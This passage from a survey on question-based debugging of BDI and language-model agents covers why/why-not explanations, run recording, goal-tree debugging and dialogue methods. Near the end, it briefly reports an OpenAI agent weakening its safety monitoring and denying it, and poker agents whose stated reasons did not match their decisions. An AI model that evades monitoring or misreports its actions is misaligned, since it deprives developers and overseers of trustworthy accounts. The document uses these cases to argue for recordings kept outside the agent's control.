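The two studies also differed in the questions people asked. In Alice, 19 of 24 questions were about something that hadn't happened. In the later experiment, hardly anyone asked such a question, and those who did became frustrated because the answer could take up to a minute. A developer who wants to know why an agent dropped a goal or broke a duty is asking about something that didn't happen, so a debugger for these agents needs to answer "why didn't" questions quickly.

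### From program output to beliefs and plans

Hindriks proposed question-based debugging for agents in 2012, apparently without knowing about the Whyline. He observed that an agent's behaviour comes from its beliefs and goals, which give it reasons to act, and from the rules that turn those reasons into actions. In his approach, the answer to "Why did you do that?" therefore gives the condition of the rule that applied and the precondition of the action.

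Winikoff turned this sketch into exact definitions for programs whose plans contain several steps. His general principle is that an explanation points to an earlier moment when something else could have happened and would have prevented the action. There are usually many such moments, so the debugger reports the closest one and lets the developer ask "why?" again. Repeated questions eventually lead back to the goal she gave the agent.

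The answer to "Why did you do this step?" has three parts:

- the event that called for a plan;
- why the agent used the plan containing this step, which means that the plan's condition was true and that every plan earlier in the list either had a false condition or had already failed;
- why each earlier step in the plan succeeded.

The answer to "Why did you not do that step?" is one of the following:

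- the condition of the plan containing the step was false;
- the agent tried that plan, but it failed before reaching the step;
- the agent never tried that plan because an earlier one succeeded.

The debugger answers "Why did you believe this?" by finding the step that made the belief true. "Why did you not believe that?" is harder to answer because the cause may be something that never happened. Many different steps could have produced the missing belief, so Winikoff suggests listing them only if the developer asks or if the belief was never true during the run.

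In the block example, the developer can find the fault with four questions:

1. She asks why the robot tried to pick up another block. It was using its plan for fetching a block, whose condition was true: it needed blue, it knew of a second blue block, and it was not holding that block.
2. She asks why it didn't go to the delivery point instead. The debugger replies that it did, one step later. The correct plan was therefore available but came second.
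3. She asks why the condition of the fetching plan was true. The robot's last delivery had made blue the next colour, and the rest of the condition was already true.
4. She asks why the robot believed that it was not holding the second block. This had been true since the program started.

The last answer reveals the fault. The condition checks whether the robot is holding *that* block, but it should check whether the robot is holding *any* block. With an ordinary debugger, the developer would have to search backwards through the run for the moment the condition became true.

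The same definitions would work for the office agent if its designer wrote it as a list of plans. A developer who asked why it did not attend the meeting might learn that the interview plan came earlier in the list and succeeded. That explanation would be faithful, but she would not learn whether somebody had put the interview first deliberately.

Winikoff implemented the definitions and expected them to help developers substantially, but left a user study for future work. His prototype also could not handle multiple agents or a single agent pursuing several activities at once, two of the main things that make agents hard to debug.

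### Recording a run so that a developer can go backwards

These answers require a record of the run, and recording can slow a program so much that it behaves differently. Earlier recorders for other kinds of software made programs run 2 to 300 times slower. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) showed that recording an agent's run can be practical. Agent programs make decisions in terms of beliefs and goals, so a recorder can store changes to these and ignore most of the underlying computation.

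Their recorder stores each change to the agent's perceptions, messages, beliefs and goals, along with the line of code the agent had reached. To return to an earlier moment, it undoes the changes one by one. Koeman's dissertation compares this with storing the agent's whole state each time, using four agents that played a fast-moving combat game for one minute:

| What the recorder stored | Decision cycles completed | Storage |
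|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3,256 | none |
| changes and positions in the code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| the whole state each time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording only the changes slowed the agents by about 10%. A developer could go back from the end of a one-minute run to its beginning in about half a second.

Koeman then ran 126 student-written systems almost 23,000 times in total to check whether this small delay affected which failures appeared. The same failures occurred with and without recording, and the number of runs needed to reproduce them did not differ significantly (*p* = .43). This is strong evidence that developers can leave the recorder on, so that they have a record of a rare failure the first time it happens instead of having to run the program up to 300 times to see it again. The experiment doesn't show how much time the recordings save, because the students did not use them to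 debug their programs.

In 2019, Koeman and colleagues combined these recordings with Winikoff's "why?" answers. They numbered each of an agent's activities so that their program could follow one activity through a recording in which several were interleaved. This removed one of the limits of Winikoff's prototype, but the new program did not yet answer "why not?" questions. In an informal evaluation, the developers of an agent that inspects oil rigs looked at sample explanations and said that they would be useful to the agent's operators.

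### Letting the debugger ask the questions

A developer who debugs by asking "why?" has to think of the right question. In *algorithmic debugging*, which Ehud Shapiro proposed for logic programs in 1982, the debugger selects the questions, and the developer judges whether the answers are correct. Ahlbrecht adapted this to BDI agents by arranging an agent's goals in a tree, with each goal above the subgoals the agent adopted to achieve it.

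The debugger starts with the top-level goal and shows the developer what the agent believed when it finished working on that goal. The developer then judges whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it was right to adopt it. If the agent should not have adopted the goal, the debugger has found the fault. If the agent achieved the goal, the debugger skips the subgoals below it. Otherwise, it moves down to those subgoals. If a goal failed but all its subgoals succeeded, the fault should be in the plan for that goal.

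Ahlbrecht's example is a robot that has to find a red block, package it in another room and deliver it. The delivery fails without an error message. There are 12 goals in the tree, but if the developer agrees that the robot was right to adopt them all, she has to judge only four:

1. **Complete the task:** not achieved.
2. **Get ready:** achieved, so the debugger skips four goals about charging and resetting.
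3. **Hold a red block:** achieved, so it skips three goals about searching.
4. **Package the block:** not achieved. The block is packaged, but the robot is no longer holding it.

The plan for packaging tells the robot to put the block down but not to pick it up again.

How much checking the developer avoids depends on the shape of the tree. The developer still has to check goals one at a time if each goal leads to only one other, or if the agent keeps readopting a goal until it succeeds. The debugger can also fail to trace an activity if an action takes effect only later, because the agent's response to that effect may start a new tree.

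Skipping every achieved goal is risky when an agent is bound by norms. Suppose a delivery robot drives through a forbidden corridor and arrives on time. The developer would confirm that it achieved its goal, and the debugger would skip the part of the tree that contains the violation. Ahlbrecht lists a question that would catch this: whether pursuing the goal had only the desired side effects. However, his method relies mainly on his other two questions. A designer could have the debugger also ask whether the agent broke a norm, and continue down the tree whenever the answer is yes.

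One advantage of this method over the Whyline is that it uses the developer's knowledge of what the agent should have done. If she didn't want the office agent to join the strike, she could say so as soon as the debugger asked whether that goal was right.

### Finding where two accounts diverge

Dennis and Oren let both sides ask questions. Each side has its own version of what happened, including what the agent perceived, what it believed and which plan it chose at each moment. The two sides reveal these versions gradually until they find where they differ.

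In one example, a Mars rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to collect a sample. The dialogue goes as follows:

1. The human asks why the rover did not drive on, and the rover asks why it should have.
2. The human names the plan for driving on, which requires the rover to be at the waypoint, to have the goal of reaching the sample and to be on safe terrain.
3. The two agree about the first two conditions.
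4. The human says that the terrain has been safe since time 6. The rover says that it has been unsafe since time 15.
5. The human asks why, and the rover replies that it perceived the change.

The dialogue stops there because a perception comes from outside the program, which cannot explain it further. A developer would now check the sensor. A dialogue can also end when one side mentions a plan that the other doesn't have, or when the two rank their plans differently. A difference in ranking ends the dialogue in another example, where a robot in a nuclear waste store inspects the barrels first although the human thinks the walls have priority.

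Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends, because the questions keep moving to earlier moments and the run has a beginning. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will lead them to a difference in perceptions, plans or rankings. To find that difference, a participant should always ask why and never accept a statement that conflicts with its own version.

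The proofs assume that both sides reason correctly from what they believe. A real developer may forget a belief or misapply a rule, as the Pac-Man programmer apparently did when she overlooked the big dot. Dennis and Oren left such mistakes for future work and used a second program as the "human" in both examples. Each dialogue also finds only one disagreement, so a developer with several wrong assumptions would have to correct one and start again.

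### A wrong priority that the agent defends correctly

A dialogue that defends a plan can miss a fault that this search for differences would find. Suppose the office agent's designer meant to rank the report above the strike but entered them in the wrong order. The agent goes on strike, and the developer asks why it dropped the report. In the Socratic discussion, the defender cites the strike and wins. The answer is faithful and the agent's own rules justify the plan, but the wrong ranking never comes up in the dialogue.

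In a dialogue like Dennis and Oren's, the agent would name its plan for the strike and the developer her plan for the report. One of them would say which plan came first in its own list, and the developer would know which setting to check. But they could not tell which ranking was right. If she had made the same mistake in her own version, they would find no disagreement.

The defence of a plan is still useful for debugging because it limits the search to the goals and norms it cites. The Whyline similarly leads a developer to the faulty code without telling her what is wrong with it. She would have only a few things to check, including the strike, and she would find the mistake quickly if the agent also stated the ranking behind each answer.

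Arguments can also reveal faults in the program that chooses the plan. If the office agent carried out plan 1, which is unjustified, the defender would lose. The developer would then know that the agent had not followed its own rules, and would not need to change its norms or rankings. Dennis and Oren's dialogue does not test for this, because it assumes that both sides apply the rules correctly.

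### Agents built on language models

An agent that runs on a language model has no list of plans with conditions, so a debugger cannot answer "why?" questions the way Winikoff's does. It could prompt the model for a reason, but the reply may leave out the actual cause. For example, some poker agents stated a rule correctly and then decided on other grounds, so a developer who relied on their explanations would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

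Recordings and goal trees depend less on how the agent makes its decisions. Vineis and colleagues' program, which checks a trace against the user's requirements, already works much like an algorithmic debugger, but without needing a person to answer its questions. It could point to the step where an assistant confirmed a meeting without a reply, but the evaluation did not test whether the program helped developers repair agents faster.

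After finding the step, the developer still has to fix the fault. In Winikoff's example, she can correct one condition and be confident that she has removed it. In the case of the unsupported confirmation, she could add an instruction to wait for a reply, but she would have to run the agent many times to find out whether the model ignores it in other cases.

The recording also has to be outside the agent's control. The OpenAI agent weakened its safety monitoring and denied having done so, which could have misled a developer who relied on the agent's account.

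### What a trial with developers would need to show

The Whyline is the only question-and-answer tool described here that has had a controlled trial with programmers, and they were debugging ordinary software. Winikoff, Ahlbrecht, and Dennis and Oren demonstrated their methods on examples.

A tool that does well on examples may not help developers as much. Koeman also built a testing tool that checks an agent's behaviour against conditions its developer has written. When he used it to reproduce failures from an earlier study, it located the fault in about 77% of cases. Yet 94 pairs of students who used it for an assignment rated its effectiveness at only 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 3. They complained that tests took a long time and that failures were hard to reproduce. The tool had the most trouble locating faults that made an agent do something it shouldn't have, and Koeman suggested that "why?"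 explanations might help with these.

To test whether arguments speed up debugging, researchers could give developers an agent that plans an earthquake response and ask them to repair it. They would assign the developers at random to three groups with the same interface and the same recording of the run:

- **Recording only:** they can search the recording and step backwards through it.
- **Questions:** they can also ask "why?" and "why not?" about actions and beliefs.
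- **Arguments:** they can also ask the agent to defend its plan, with the ranking behind each answer.

Each developer would work on several cases in random order. The cases should include a false belief, a norm with the wrong deadline, two goals ranked in the wrong order, a missing preference and a mistake in the code that selects the plan. A few should contain no fault, only a surprising but correct decision. The researchers would measure how long developers take to make a correct repair and test every repair in new situations, because a developer can make one failure disappear without removing its cause.

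The trial would have to be larger than Ko and Myers's. Ten people in each group were enough to detect a difference as large as 10 successes against 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 50% to 75%, researchers would need about 58 people in each of the three groups, or 174 in total.

The comparison between the second and third groups matters most because it separates the benefit of arguments from the benefit of being able to ask questions. Arguments should help most with missing preferences and mistakes in plan selection. They could do harm when a norm or ranking is wrong, because the agent will defend its decision and may convince the developer that nothing needs fixing. If the third group repaired more faults than the second in the same time, and was no more likely to declare a faulty agent correct, developers would have good reason to want agents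 that argue for their plans.
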